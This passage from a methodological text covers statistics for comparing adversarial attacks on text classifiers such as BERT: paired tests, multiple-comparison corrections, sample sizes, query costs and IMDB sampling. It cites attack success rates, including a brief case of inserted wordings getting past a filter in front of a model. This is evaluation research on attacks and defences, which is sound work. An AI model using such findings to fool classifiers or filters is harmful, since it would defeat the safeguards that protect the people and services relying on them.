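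A fourth option is to score both classifiers on the reviews that the undefended one got right. *Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) does this for defences added to a model that chooses among named options, so that a defence's own mistakes on unedited text count against it. In the example, the defended classifier ends up wrong on 479 of those 930 reviews, or 51.5%, compared with 50.0%. This rule is sensible for a filter placed in front of an unchanged classifier, but somewhat unfair to a retrained classifier because it ignores the 20 reviews that only the defended classifier labelled correctly at first.

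### Twenty tests and Holm's correction

If no real differences exist, an evaluator who runs 20 tests at the 5% threshold will get one false positive on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Tests on the same reviews are not independent, so that chance will differ, but the expected number of false positives is still one.

The number of possible tests grows quickly with the number of classifiers, because K classifiers make K(K − 1)/2 pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that testing every pair is the natural next step once an evaluator has more than two models. The IMDB table of Li and colleagues has 12 classifiers, counting the undefended one, which make 66 pairs. With three attacks, there are 198 possible comparisons of accuracy under attack alone.

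The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. Holm's correction gives the same protection and finds more real differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by the number of tests m, the next by m − 1, and so on, until it multiplies the largest by 1. If an adjusted value would be lower than the one before it, it takes that previous value instead.

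Suppose an evaluator compares a new attack with five older ones on the same reviews.

| Raw p | Multiplier | Holm-adjusted p | Bonferroni-adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 5 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.011 | 4 | 0.044 | 0.055 |
| 0.020 | 3 | 0.060 | 0.100 |
| 0.030 | 2 | 0.060 | 0.150 |
| 0.400 | 1 | 0.400 | 1 |

Four of the raw p-values are below 0.05. Two remain below 0.05 after Holm's correction, and one after Bonferroni's. Holm's correction multiplies the fourth p-value, 0.030, by 2 to give 0.060. If the raw value had been 0.025, the product would have been 0.050, but the adjusted value would still be 0.060 because Holm's adjusted p-values cannot decrease as the raw p-values increase.

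Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Suppose m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true. When the procedure reaches the first of these, it can have rejected at most the m − m₀ false ones, so the multiplier on its p-value is still at least m₀. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the m₀ true hypotheses to have a raw p-value of 0.05/m₀ or less. Each has at most a 0.05/m₀ chance of this, so the chance that at least one does is at most m₀ × 0.05/m₀, or 5%. The argument doesn't require the tests to be independent, so it holds for comparisons that share reviews.

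*Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) applies Holm's correction to McNemar's tests, as an attack evaluation could. It tests four pairs of classifiers on 546 patient descriptions. One pair was the chat models Gemini and Grok. Only Gemini was right on 17 descriptions and only Grok on 6, which gives a raw p-value of 0.035. This was the second smallest of the four p-values, so Holm's correction multiplied it by 3, and the adjusted value of 0.104 is not significant. A difference of 51 to 22 between two other classifiers remained significant after correction, at 0.004. The raw 0.035 comes from the exact version of McNemar's test. The less strict mid-p version would give 0.023, or 0.068 after the same multiplication, which is still not significant.

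The bootstrap interval for Gemini's lead over Grok ran from 0.4 to 3.9 points and excluded zero because it was not corrected for the four comparisons. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a study of how edited French text affects language models, also corrects its tests but not its intervals. It applies Holm jointly to 48 tests, covering six models, two edit strengths and four measures. This is acceptable if the write-up says so, as both papers do, but readers should not single out the intervals that exclude zero as findings.

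Holm's correction is also less strict than many people fear when most of the differences are large. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper on a Python library for such comparisons, reanalysed the published scores of nine language models on a test of 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction for all 36 pairs. Their raw p-values would be about 0.02 to 0.03, so all three would have been significant without correction. The number of pairs made little difference, because the other 33 gaps had smaller p-values, which left multipliers of only 3, 2 and 1 for these three. Correcting for the eight neighbouring pairs alone would have given them the same multipliers.

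With few discordant pairs, Holm's correction can make significance impossible. *CÆNL* (2026), a study of a training method for image classifiers, compared methods over six repeated training runs with an exact test whose smallest possible p-value was 0.031. Holm's first threshold for two or more comparisons is at most 0.025, so no result could have been significant, as the paper says. McNemar's exact test has the same limit. At the 0.05 level, a single comparison needs at least six discordant pairs, all in the same direction. To pass Holm's first threshold, the smallest p-value needs at least eight such pairs when there are five comparisons and ten when there are twenty.

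The correction for multiple tests depends on the claim. An evaluator who will announce any significant result among twenty should correct for all twenty, including those left out of the write-up. A claim that the new attack beats each of five rivals needs no correction, because it requires all five tests to be significant and one lucky result can't establish it. Someone screening dozens of attacks for promising ones may prefer the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false positives to 5% of the significant results on average. In the five-test example, it would count four results as significant.

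### Several attacks on one sample

Cochran's Q extends McNemar's test to three or more attacks on the same reviews. Its null hypothesis is that all the attacks break the same share. For k attacks,

Q = k(k − 1) × Σ(Tⱼ − N/k)² / ΣRᵢ(k − Rᵢ)

Tⱼ is the number of reviews that attack j breaks, N is the sum of these totals, and Rᵢ is the number of attacks that break review i. A review that all or none of the attacks break adds zero to the denominator, just as such reviews drop out of McNemar's test.

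Take the earlier attacks A and B, which broke 540 and 504 of 900 reviews, and add an attack C that breaks 522. The average is 522, so the top line is 6 × (18² + 18² + 0²) = 3,888. Suppose exactly one attack breaks 96 of the reviews and exactly two break another 90. Each of these 186 reviews adds 2 to the bottom line, for a total of 372, and Q is 10.5. With three attacks the p-value is approximately e^(−Q/2), which here is 0.005. (For other values of k, a spreadsheet gives it as CHISQ.DIST.RT(Q, k − 1).)

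The result indicates that the three attacks are not all equally successful, but it doesn't identify which ones differ. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) suggests following a significant Q with pairwise McNemar tests and a Bonferroni correction. Holm's correction also works.

| Pair | Broken by the first only | Broken by the second only | Raw p | Holm-adjusted p |
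|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90 | 54 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| C and B | 62 | 44 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| A and C | 70 | 52 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

A beats B, and C could be level with either. These results are consistent because failing to find a difference between C and A, or between C and B, does not show that either pair is equal.

An evaluator who plans to test every pair can skip Q, because Holm's correction already limits false positives among the pairs. Q is most useful when there are many attacks and the first question is whether they differ at all.

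Q assumes that the reviews are independent. *Testing the Testers* (2025) used Q to compare three platforms that grade voice assistants, on 60 recordings with five yes/no judgements each. It treated the judgements as 300 independent observations and obtained Q = 62.85, but judgements on the same recording are probably related. This hardly affects the result, because dividing Q by five, as if only the 60 recordings counted, still gives p = 0.002. If Q had been 10, the same division would have raised p from 0.007 to 0.37.

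### The best of several variants

Attack papers often report the best of several settings. Suppose ten variants of an attack all have a true ASR of 60%, and the evaluator runs each on the same 900 reviews. If their outcomes are as strongly correlated as those of A and B, the best of the ten will score about 61.4% on average. Selecting the highest score therefore overstates the ASR by about 1.4 points on average.

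The effect on a significance test is larger than this small bias suggests. A single variant would look significantly better than an equally good rival 2.5% of the time, but the best of ten would do so about 14% of the time. The evaluator can prevent this by choosing the variant on one set of reviews and testing it once on another. Otherwise, the evaluator should include all ten comparisons in Holm's correction.

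Defences have the same problem. *Lexicon-Based Random Substitute and Word-Variant Voting Models for Detecting Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tried three ways of combining a new defence with two existing ones on IMDB and Yelp reviews. One combination had the highest F1 score in 14 of 18 scenarios, but the paper names another as the best, with an average F1 of 86.26% against 86.23%. Neither result is strong evidence that one combination is better than the other. The averages differ by only 0.03 percentage points, and the 14 wins are not independent because all 18 scenarios come from the same two collections of reviews.

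Picking the best variant separately for each text is a stronger attack, and the evaluator has to count it as multiple attempts. Khan and P inserted 34 different wordings into texts given to a model behind a filter. The average wording succeeded on 18% of items, but on 84% of items at least one of the 34 succeeded. The two rates are not interchangeable because they allow different numbers of attempts per item.

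### Finding the range of p-values behind published percentages

Most papers publish success rates without the outcome for each text, so a reader can't count the discordant pairs. The percentages still limit how many there could have been, sometimes enough to determine whether a paired test would find a significant difference.

Suppose two attacks on the same n texts break k₁ and k₂ of them, where k₁ is larger and d = k₁ − k₂. The p-value is smallest if the stronger attack breaks every text the weaker one breaks, which leaves d discordant pairs in its favour and none against. It is largest if the two sets of broken texts overlap as little as possible. The number of texts that only the weaker attack breaks, c, can't exceed k₂ or n − k₁, so its maximum is the smaller of the two, and the discordant counts are then c + d and c. Every possible pairing gives a p-value between these extremes.

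In their SEP-Attack paper, Liu and colleagues attacked Alibaba Cloud's sentiment service with 100 Yelp reviews and report success rates of 64.1% for SEP-Attack and 59.8% for the runner-up, LeapAttack. They don't state how many reviews Alibaba labelled correctly before the attack, but the percentages imply 92, the only denominator up to 100 that can produce both. SEP-Attack therefore succeeded on 59 reviews and LeapAttack on 55. Four of the other five Alibaba figures also fit 92. The exception is 18.6% for Ensemble, which fits 18 of 97, the denominator behind the paper's Google Cloud results. It may be a copying error.

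SEP-Attack broke four more reviews than LeapAttack on this service. If it broke all 55 that LeapAttack broke plus four others, the discordant pairs split 4–0 and the exact McNemar p-value is 0.125. With the least possible overlap, they split 37–33 and p is about 0.7. The exact test therefore can't reach significance under any pairing. The asymptotic test can reach it only in the 4–0 case, where p is 0.046. The published lead is not evidence that SEP-Attack is better than LeapAttack on this service.

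The same calculation gives very different results elsewhere in the paper. The denominators below are inferred from the sample of 500 texts, each classifier's stated accuracy and the rounding. MR is a set of short film reviews, BBA is an attack that queries the target, and "random weights" is SEP-Attack with the substitute classifiers weighted at random instead of by its usual method.

| SEP-Attack compared with | Texts broken | Smallest exact p | Largest exact p |
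|---|---|---|---|
| LeapAttack: Alibaba, Yelp | 59 and 55 of 92 | 0.125 | 0.7 |
| TextFooler: LSTM, MR | 328 and 318 of 418 | 0.002 | 0.5 |
| Random weights: BERT, Yelp | 451 and 435 of 485 | 0.00003 | 0.1 |
| BBA: BERT, IMDB | 450 and 206 of 454 | below 10⁻⁶⁰ | below 10⁻⁶⁰ |

The IMDB gap between SEP-Attack's 99.1% and BBA's 45.4% is too large to be sampling noise, however much the sets of reviews they broke overlap. SEP-Attack left only four reviews unbroken, so BBA can have broken at most four that SEP-Attack missed. A small p-value doesn't make the comparison like for like, because BBA had 100 queries per review, while SEP-Attack had 10 plus four substitute classifiers to prepare on. Ensemble, which also had 10 queries per review and prepares on substitutes, reached 37.4%.

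The percentages in the two middle rows aren't enough to determine whether the differences are statistically significant, which would require the outcomes for each text. Assuming that the attacks tend to succeed on the same texts, as attacks usually do, narrows the range of possible p-values, because an unpaired test then gives an approximate upper limit. Chandrahas relies on this assumption to reanalyse the language models, for which the paper published only total scores. For SEP-Attack and LeapAttack on Alibaba, the assumption lowers the upper limit from about 0.7 to 0.54. For random weights on Yelp, it lowers the limit from 0.1 to about 0.07, which is still not conclusive.

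Ablations remove one part of a method to see whether it matters, and the small differences they report often amount to one or two texts. When Liu and colleagues removed the step that selects the most promising edited versions, SEP-Attack's success rate on a set of news articles fell from 58.8% to 58.4%. With about 500 texts, each is worth roughly 0.2 points, so the difference is two articles. Even if the attack succeeded on two more articles with the step and lost none, an exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.5. On Yelp, the same table shows 92.7% without the step and 99.1% with it, but the paper's main results give SEP-Attack 93.0% on Yelp and 99.1% on IMDB, so the 99.1% in the Yelp comparison is probably in the wrong place. With 93.0%, the gain on Yelp is one or two reviews.

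They also tried eight values of a setting that controls this selection step. The success rates ranged from 58.2% to 58.8% on the news articles and from 92.7% to 93.0% on Yelp. Their chosen value beat a value of zero by two texts on the news articles and tied with it at 93.0% on Yelp. They cite the chosen value's advantage over zero as support for the step.

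## How many reviews are needed

The differences in SEP-Attack's ablations were only one or two texts out of about 500, too small for any test to distinguish from chance. A short calculation before the run would have shown this. An evaluator should choose the sample size before running the attack, because someone who chooses it after seeing results can keep adding texts until they get the answer they want by chance. The sample size depends on whether the aim is to measure one rate to a given precision or to detect a difference between two rates.

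### Planning for precision

The Wald formula gives the margin h on either side of an observed share as 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for n gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/h²

Here p is a guess at the ASR. The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 50%, so an evaluator with no idea of the rate can safely assume 50%.

| Margin on either side | ASR near 50% | ASR near 20% or 80% | ASR near 10% or 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
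| 10 points | 97 attacked texts | 62 | 35 |
| 5 points | 385 | 246 | 139 |
| 3 points | 1,068 | 683 | 385 |
| 1 point | 9,604 | 6,147 | 3,458 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many texts. The Wald formula is good enough for planning when the ASR is not close to 0% or 100%, even if the write-up will use the Wilson interval. With 385 texts and an ASR of 50%, both formulas give a margin of 5.0 points. For rates very close to 0% or 100%, the rule of three is a better guide.

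These numbers count attacked texts, and dividing them by the clean accuracy gives the number to sample. Attacking 385 texts takes a sample of about 428 at 90% clean accuracy, and 491 at the 78.5% of the LSTM in the TextAttack example. A sample of 428 will usually yield within about 12 of the 385 texts needed. Labelling an unedited text takes only one query, so the evaluator can instead keep drawing texts until the classifier has labelled 385 correctly, and then start the attack. For the accuracy drop, n already counts all sampled texts and needs no conversion.

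Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) report a margin of this kind in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*. They attacked systems that check factual claims, with 10 queries per claim, and report success rates of 20% to 40% on the modern systems, give or take 4.3 points. About 500 attacked claims would give that margin at a success rate of 40%, and a margin of 3.5 points at 20%.

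### Planning for a paired test

A comparison of two attacks needs two inputs. One is δ, the true difference that the evaluator wants to be able to detect. The other is ψ, the share of texts that will be discordant pairs. For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold,

n = (1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − δ²))²/δ²

This follows from scoring each text +1 if only the first attack breaks it, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the observed difference in success rates. The squared score is 1 for a discordant pair and 0 for any other text, so its average is ψ. The variance of a score is therefore ψ − δ², which equals ψ if the attacks are equally successful.

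McNemar's test gives a significant result when the observed difference exceeds 1.96√(ψ/n), where √(ψ/n) is the standard error if there is no true difference. The observed difference varies around δ with a standard error of √((ψ − δ²)/n). In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the mean, so for 80% power, δ must be 0.84 of these standard errors above the threshold. Solving δ = 1.96√(ψ/n) + 0.84√((ψ − δ²)/n) for n gives the formula.

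For δ = 5 points and ψ = 15%, the first term is 1.96 × 0.387 = 0.759 and the second is 0.84 × 0.384 = 0.323. The square of their sum is 1.17, and dividing that by 0.05² gives about 470 texts. The table gives other cases, rounded to the nearest ten.

| Difference to detect, δ | ψ = 10% | ψ = 15% | ψ = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 80 | 120 | 230 |
| 5 points | 310 | 470 | 940 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,300 | 2,610 |
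| 2 points | 1,960 | 2,940 | 5,880 |

Since δ² is usually much smaller than ψ, the formula is close to 8ψ/δ², which is easy to work out in one's head. Doubling the share of discordant pairs doubles the sample, and halving the difference quadruples it. In a spreadsheet, the 470 comes from `=((1.96*SQRT(0.15)+0.84*SQRT(0.15-0.05^2))/0.05)^2`, and Zarathu's *mcnemar 2 sided* gives short R code for the same calculation. When two attacks target one classifier, n is the number of attacked texts, and dividing it by the clean accuracy gives the number of texts to sample. When two classifiers are compared on accuracy under attack, n is the total number of sampled texts.

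Detecting a large difference takes very few reviews. The earlier random-edit control succeeded on 13.3% of reviews and the attack on 60%. About 20 attacked reviews would be enough to detect a gap of that size, even if success with one method were unrelated to success with the other. Showing that the attack beats a good rival by 2 percentage points takes thousands of reviews.

Three adjustments are common:

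- For 90% power, replace 0.84 with 1.28. The 470 texts become about 630.
- If Holm's correction will cover five comparisons, plan for the strictest threshold it can apply, which is 0.01. This replaces 1.96 with 2.58, and the 470 become about 700.
- If the test will be the exact or continuity-corrected version of McNemar's, add up to 2/δ texts, which is 40 for a difference of 5 points and 100 for 2 points. This allowance fits the calculations by Fagerland and colleagues. To detect a 15-point difference, the asymptotic version needed 103 pairs on average and mid-p 104, but the exact version needed 113 and the continuity-corrected one 114.

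According to *Power and sample size evaluation for the mcnemar test*, the published formulas for this sample size differ mainly in the variance they assume when a real difference exists. *The POWER Procedure*, a manual page for the statistics program SAS, credits the version above to R. J. Connor (1987) and also gives one by Olli Miettinen (1968). Miettinen's formula tends to be slightly more accurate but can give too few texts, while Connor's tends to give slightly too many. In the first worked case, Miettinen's gives 458 and Connor's gives 469. This difference is negligible compared with the uncertainty in ψ, so Connor's simpler formula is the sensible choice.

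An unpaired comparison, with a separate random sample for each attack, needs far more texts. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂ and their average is p̄, each sample needs

n = (1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))²/δ²

To tell 60% from 65%, an unpaired design needs about 1,470 texts per attack, or 2,940 attack runs in total. A paired design, which runs both attacks on the same texts, needs 470 texts and 940 runs if the attacks' outcomes differ on 15% of the texts (ψ = 15%).

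### Estimating the share of discordant pairs

The two success rates limit ψ even before any data arrive. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives the range for two medical tests applied to the same patients, and the same reasoning holds for attacks. At the lower end, where the two attacks overlap as much as possible, ψ equals the difference between the rates. The upper end of the range is p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂, the value for two attacks whose successes are unrelated. For 60% and 65% the range is 5% to 47%, and the sample runs from about 155 texts to 1,470. The top figure matches the unpaired design. (ψ could be higher still if each attack did best on the texts that defeated the other, but that is unusual.)

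This range is too wide to be much help, so the evaluator should run both attacks on a small pilot sample and count the discordant pairs. Suppose 15 of 100 pilot texts are discordant. The Wilson interval for ψ is then 9% to 23%, which means that detecting a 5-point difference would take between about 290 and 730 texts. Planning for 470, the sample size if ψ is 15%, would be a reasonable risk, but 730 would be safe.

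δ should be the smallest difference that would matter to someone choosing between the attacks, not the difference observed in the pilot. With 100 texts and 15 discordant pairs, the standard error of the difference is nearly 4 points, so a pilot could easily show a 5-point lead when the attacks are equally effective.

Two similar attacks will have a lower ψ than two dissimilar ones. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) observe in *OASIS* that attacks with different search methods succeed on different texts. They report that strong attacks often succeed on many of the same texts, while a weaker one may break texts that the stronger ones missed. A ψ estimated from two versions of TextFooler could therefore be much too low for comparing TextFooler with an attack that works on a different principle.

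The evaluator can also correct a bad guess of ψ during the main run. After half the texts, the evaluator counts the discordant pairs without looking at which attack each one favours, puts the new ψ into the formula and extends the run if necessary. Medical researchers call this blinded sample-size re-estimation. It doesn't raise the false-positive rate, because if the attacks are equally good, each discordant pair is equally likely to favour either one, however many pairs there are. This protection is lost if the evaluator looks at which attack is ahead.

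### Checking the plan by simulation

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) recommends estimating power by simulation, which works for any test and any design. Its worked example compares a new classifier with an old one on 500 texts.

1. Choose the test, the threshold and the sample size. Here they are McNemar's test, 5% and 500 texts.
2. Write the assumed truth as probabilities. The classifiers are both right or both wrong on 90% of texts, only the new one is right on 6%, and only the old one is right on 4%. The true difference is 2 points and ψ is 10%.
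3. Draw 500 imaginary texts with these probabilities and run the test on the resulting counts.
4. Record the observed difference and whether it was significant in the right direction.
5. Repeat thousands of times. The share of significant results is the power.

The power was about 0.25, so about three out of four such experiments would miss the real improvement. The formula gives 0.29 for the same case. The exact version of McNemar's test is strict, which would account for a difference of about this size.

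The experiments that did reach significance overstated the true difference by a factor of 1.9 on average, showing about 4 points instead of 2. This exaggeration is known as a Type M (magnitude) error. The exact test makes some overstatement unavoidable. With 50 discordant pairs, which 500 texts would typically give, the narrowest significant split is 33 to 17. That is a difference of 16 texts, or 3.2 points, so an experiment that measured the true 2 points could not be significant. With 2,000 texts, the power rose to nearly 80% and the exaggeration fell to a factor of 1.1.

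The example applies directly to two attacks tested on the same reviews. A reader who sees a new attack beat an old one by a statistically significant 4 points on 500 reviews should suspect that the real lead is smaller, especially if larger leads are rare in that area of research.

A simulation takes more work than the formula, but it can handle plans that have no formula. For example, the evaluator might want to compare two ASRs with different denominators, compare average query counts, or use reviews grouped by film, which provide less information than the same number of unrelated reviews. In each case, the simulated texts need the same structure as the real ones.

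Card and colleagues also suggest ways to find the inputs, such as taking them from validation data, the texts set aside for tuning a model. Among 144 systems on a question-answering benchmark called SQuAD 2.0, both the accuracy differences and the agreement rates on validation data had correlations of 0.99 with those on the test data. This is encouraging for pilot runs, although those systems answered questions that no attack had altered. Card and colleagues advise against calculating power afterwards from the observed difference, because this only restates the p-value. A result with p = 0.05 has an "observed power" of about 50%, whatever the sample size.

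Card and colleagues' survey of benchmarks shows how test sets can become too small. One benchmark was SST-2, whose test set has 1,821 short sentences from film reviews. In May 2020 the best model labelled 97.2% of them correctly. Card and colleagues estimated that a rival would have to be 1.02 points better for the test set to detect the difference with 80% power, or 1.34 points better if the two models were tested on separate samples. The papers that claimed a new record on SST-2 had improved on their baselines by 0.57 points on average. The survey covered 57 claimed improvements across the collection of tasks that included SST-2, and the researchers estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power. They suggested enlarging SST-2 or no longer using it for such comparisons. The scores are now out of date, but the same calculation applies whenever two classifiers are both close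 to perfect.

A test on the same 1,821 sentences is much less sensitive when it compares two attacks than when it compares the two classifiers. The minimum detectable difference of about 1 point for the classifiers depends on their agreeing on roughly 97.5% of sentences, which makes ψ, the share on which they disagree, only 2.5%. Two attacks usually disagree more often. With about 1,770 attacked sentences, the minimum detectable difference is 2.6 points if ψ is 15% and 3.6 points if it is 30%.

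### What published samples can detect

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 random test texts per dataset with TextFooler, following a 2018 paper on a genetic attack, and most later papers have used that number or fewer. Yoo and colleagues attacked 1,000 Yelp reviews but 500 short film reviews. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, used 1,000 texts per dataset. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) also used 1,000 per dataset and kept the same texts for every method, which made paired tests possible. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, attacked 1,000 IMDB reviews. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, attacked 500 texts per dataset.

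The next table shows what can be measured with such samples if clean accuracy is 90%. The last three columns give the minimum detectable difference, in percentage points, between two attacks on the same reviews. This difference is approximately 2.8√(ψ/n).

| Reviews sampled | Attacked | Margin on one ASR near 50% | ψ = 5% | ψ = 15% | ψ = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 10.3 | too few pairs | 11.3 | 16.0 |
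| 500 | 450 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 25,000 (all IMDB test reviews) | 22,500 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The usual 1,000 reviews are more than enough to show that an attack works and to separate a strong attack from a weak one, but too few to rank attacks that are 1 or 2 points apart, unless the attacks succeed on almost exactly the same reviews. The test set of short film reviews that Jin and colleagues used contains only about 1,000, so a finer comparison on such reviews requires more data.

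In one comparison, *PivotAttack* reports that with 100 queries per Yelp review, its new attack succeeded on 9.7% of reviews and TextHacker on 7.4%. If the true difference is 2.3 points, detecting it with 80% power would take at least about 340 attacked reviews, and about 2,300 if the two attacks' successes were independent. A sample of 1,000 may or may not be enough, depending on how much those successes overlap.

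Yoo and colleagues compared two of the most thorough search methods, particle swarm optimisation and beam search. Particle swarm, which evolves a population of edited texts, had an ASR 1.2 points higher on average and used 6.3 times as many queries. An average over many comparisons can be more precise than any one of them, but this one describes none of the three datasets well. Particle swarm's lead works out at 2.8 points on Yelp, 0.3 points on the short film reviews and −0.3 points on a set of sentence pairs. A sample of 1,000 texts is easily enough to detect the biggest single gap, 74.9% against 67.3% on Yelp. The 0.3 points on film reviews amount to one or two texts out of 500 and are no reason to prefer either method.

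Comparing success rates is almost pointless when they are near 100%. On IMDB, Enhos and colleagues report 99.70% for their attack, 99.58% for BERT-Attack and 99.01% for TextFooler. The top two differ by 0.12 points, or about one review in a thousand. Detecting a true difference of that size would take at least 6,500 attacked reviews. If the two attacks' failures were unrelated, it would take nearly 40,000, which is more than the IMDB test set holds. A small sample would be enough to show that the attacks differ in the number of queries they use per review, 27 against 787. Enhos and colleagues present their attack as one that uses fewer queries and has a comparable success rate, and their sample can't support a stronger claim.

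Small samples also cause problems when researchers use them to choose a method. *OASIS* runs three attacks in sequence on each text, and a later attack takes over when an earlier one fails. Seven attacks allow 210 ordered sequences of three, and *OASIS* chooses among them with a development set of 100 short film reviews. At ψ = 15%, two sequences would have to differ by around 11 points for a test on 100 reviews to separate them reliably. Many sequences share attacks and will have a lower ψ, but the winner may still have come first by chance, and another 100 reviews might have led to a different choice. This doesn't bias the later results, because *OASIS* fixes the sequence before testing it on other datasets.

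### The cost in queries

TextFooler uses 1,134 queries per IMDB review, so attacking the 470 reviews in the first worked case requires about 530,000 queries for that attack alone. Attacking the 5,880 reviews needed to detect a 2-point difference at ψ = 30% would take about 6.7 million. Yoo and Qi needed nearly five hours (17,268 seconds) to run TextFooler on 1,000 IMDB reviews.

The time needed varies greatly between attacks. The averages per review in the next table come from Enhos and colleagues, who attacked a BERT model on IMDB. The last two columns show their times multiplied by the two sample sizes.

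| Attack | Queries per review | Seconds per review | Time for 470 reviews | Time for 5,880 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 27 | 8.7 | 1.1 hours | 14 hours |
| TextFooler | 107 | 22 | 2.9 hours | 1.5 days |
| PWWS | 1,439 | 105 | 14 hours | 7 days |
| Particle swarm | 104,624 | 482 | 2.6 days | 33 days |

TextFooler needed 107 queries here, less than a tenth of the 1,134 that Jin and colleagues report for the same dataset and type of classifier. Enhos and colleagues trained their BERT model on only 1,000 reviews, which may have made it easier to fool. Published query counts are therefore a poor guide to how many queries a new test will need, and the pilot run should measure that number as well as ψ.

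A query budget for each review limits the total number of queries. Guo and colleagues allow 400, 700 or 1,000 queries per IMDB review. With a limit of 1,000, comparing two attacks takes at most 940,000 queries on 470 reviews and nearly 12 million on 5,880. That may be practical on one's own hardware but too expensive on a commercial service that charges per query.

Cutting the query budget to test more reviews changes the ASR being measured and can change which attack has the higher ASR. Speeding up the attack can cause the same problem. Yoo and Qi roughly halved TextFooler's running time by ranking words with the classifier's gradients, but this made it a different attack that needs access to the classifier's internals.

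A better way to reduce the work is to reuse results. If the older attack's outcome for each review is available, and the classifier and the rules are unchanged, the evaluator only has to run the new attack. Otherwise, the evaluator can settle for a larger δ. At ψ = 15%, aiming to detect a difference of 5 points instead of 2 cuts the sample from 2,940 reviews to 470, and for many purposes a 2-point lead wouldn't change the choice of attack.

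### Stopping early

Card and colleagues point out that anyone who keeps collecting data until the result is significant will always find significance eventually, even when there is no real difference. This is a risk with runs that take days, because it's tempting to check the p-value now and then and stop once it falls below 0.05.

Suppose two attacks are equally good, and the evaluator tests after every 100 reviews up to 1,000. A single test at the end would give a false positive about 5% of the time, but ten tests along the way give at least one about 19% of the time. The figure is 8% for two tests, 14% for five and 25% for twenty. As reviews accumulate, the lead shifts back and forth between the attacks by chance. Testing once at a fixed sample size gives the evaluator one chance to find a large lead, while testing repeatedly gives several, and an evaluator who stops at the first significant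 result doesn't see the lead shrink afterward.

Stopping early because the result looks hopeless is less dangerous, since it can't create a false positive. Extending a finished run because p came out at 0.08 is the same mistake as stopping early at a significant result, because the evaluator would have stopped if p had been 0.04.

A planned sequential design allows early stopping without this problem. The evaluator fixes the number of tests before the run and uses a stricter threshold at each one, so that the total chance of a false positive stays at 5%. The figures below are for two standard schemes with one test halfway and one at the end, assuming a true difference of 5 points and a ψ of 15%.

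| Design, all with 80% power | Threshold halfway | Threshold at the end | Largest sample | Chance of stopping halfway | Average sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single test | none | 0.05 | 470 | none | 470 |
| Pocock | 0.029 | 0.029 | 520 | 46% | 400 |
| O'Brien-Fleming | 0.005 | 0.048 | 470 | 21% | 420 |

Pocock's scheme uses fewer reviews on average but requires a larger sample if the test doesn't stop early, which it rarely does when there is no real difference. It suits an evaluator who expects a large difference and pays for every query. The O'Brien-Fleming scheme adds almost no reviews to the maximum sample, and its final threshold is close to the usual 0.05. It suits an evaluator who can run the full sample but would prefer to stop early. Both schemes require the reviews to run in random order, because otherwise the first half won't represent the whole.

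A sequential design keeps the p-value valid, but the estimated difference after an early stop still tends to be too large. Under Pocock's scheme, a run that has covered 260 reviews at the halfway test, with ψ of 15%, can stop there only if the observed lead is at least 5.2 points, even if the true lead is 3. The write-up should therefore state the planned tests and thresholds and where the run stopped. If the exact size of the lead matters, the evaluator should attack the remaining reviews anyway.

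## Drawing the reviews from IMDB

The calculations so far assume that the evaluator draws the reviews at random. Taking the first 1,000 in the file is easier, and some attack software does this by default. With IMDB, those reviews can all have the same label and cover only a few dozen films.

### How the dataset is built

The IMDB test set contains 12,500 positive and 12,500 negative reviews, and none of its films appear in the training set. Maas and colleagues separated the films because they found that about half the test reviews in the standard splits of an older 2,000-review benchmark had a training review of the same film with the same label. A classifier could therefore score well on that benchmark by memorising character names. Pooling all 50,000 IMDB reviews and splitting them again at random brings this problem back, and will probably make the clean accuracy too high.

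The dataset is limited to 30 reviews per film because reviews of the same film tend to have correlated ratings, according to *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, a copy of the dataset's README file on Hugging Face. In the older benchmark, 406 films had more than one review, and for 249 of them (61%) every review had the same label. If labels were unrelated to the film, this would have happened for at most about half of them.

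Stanford's download page, *Large Movie Review Dataset*, describes the reviews as "highly polar", since the labelled sets leave out ratings of 5 and 6. Attacks can probably change a classifier's prediction more easily on middling reviews, so an attack's success rate may be lower on IMDB than on the full range of film reviews.

### What the first 1,000 reviews contain

The original download keeps positive and negative reviews in separate folders, so software that reads one folder after the other produces a list sorted by label. The Python library textacy reads the positive test folder first, and its first 1,000 test reviews are all positive. Hugging Face's version appears to put negative reviews first. A preview of one copy there starts with dozens of negative reviews grouped by film, including more than 15 in a row of *The Zombie Chronicles* and about a dozen of *Ned Kelly*. The preview seems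 to show training reviews, but the test reviews are probably in the same order. Two evaluators who both attack "the first 1,000 test reviews" could therefore have no reviews in common.

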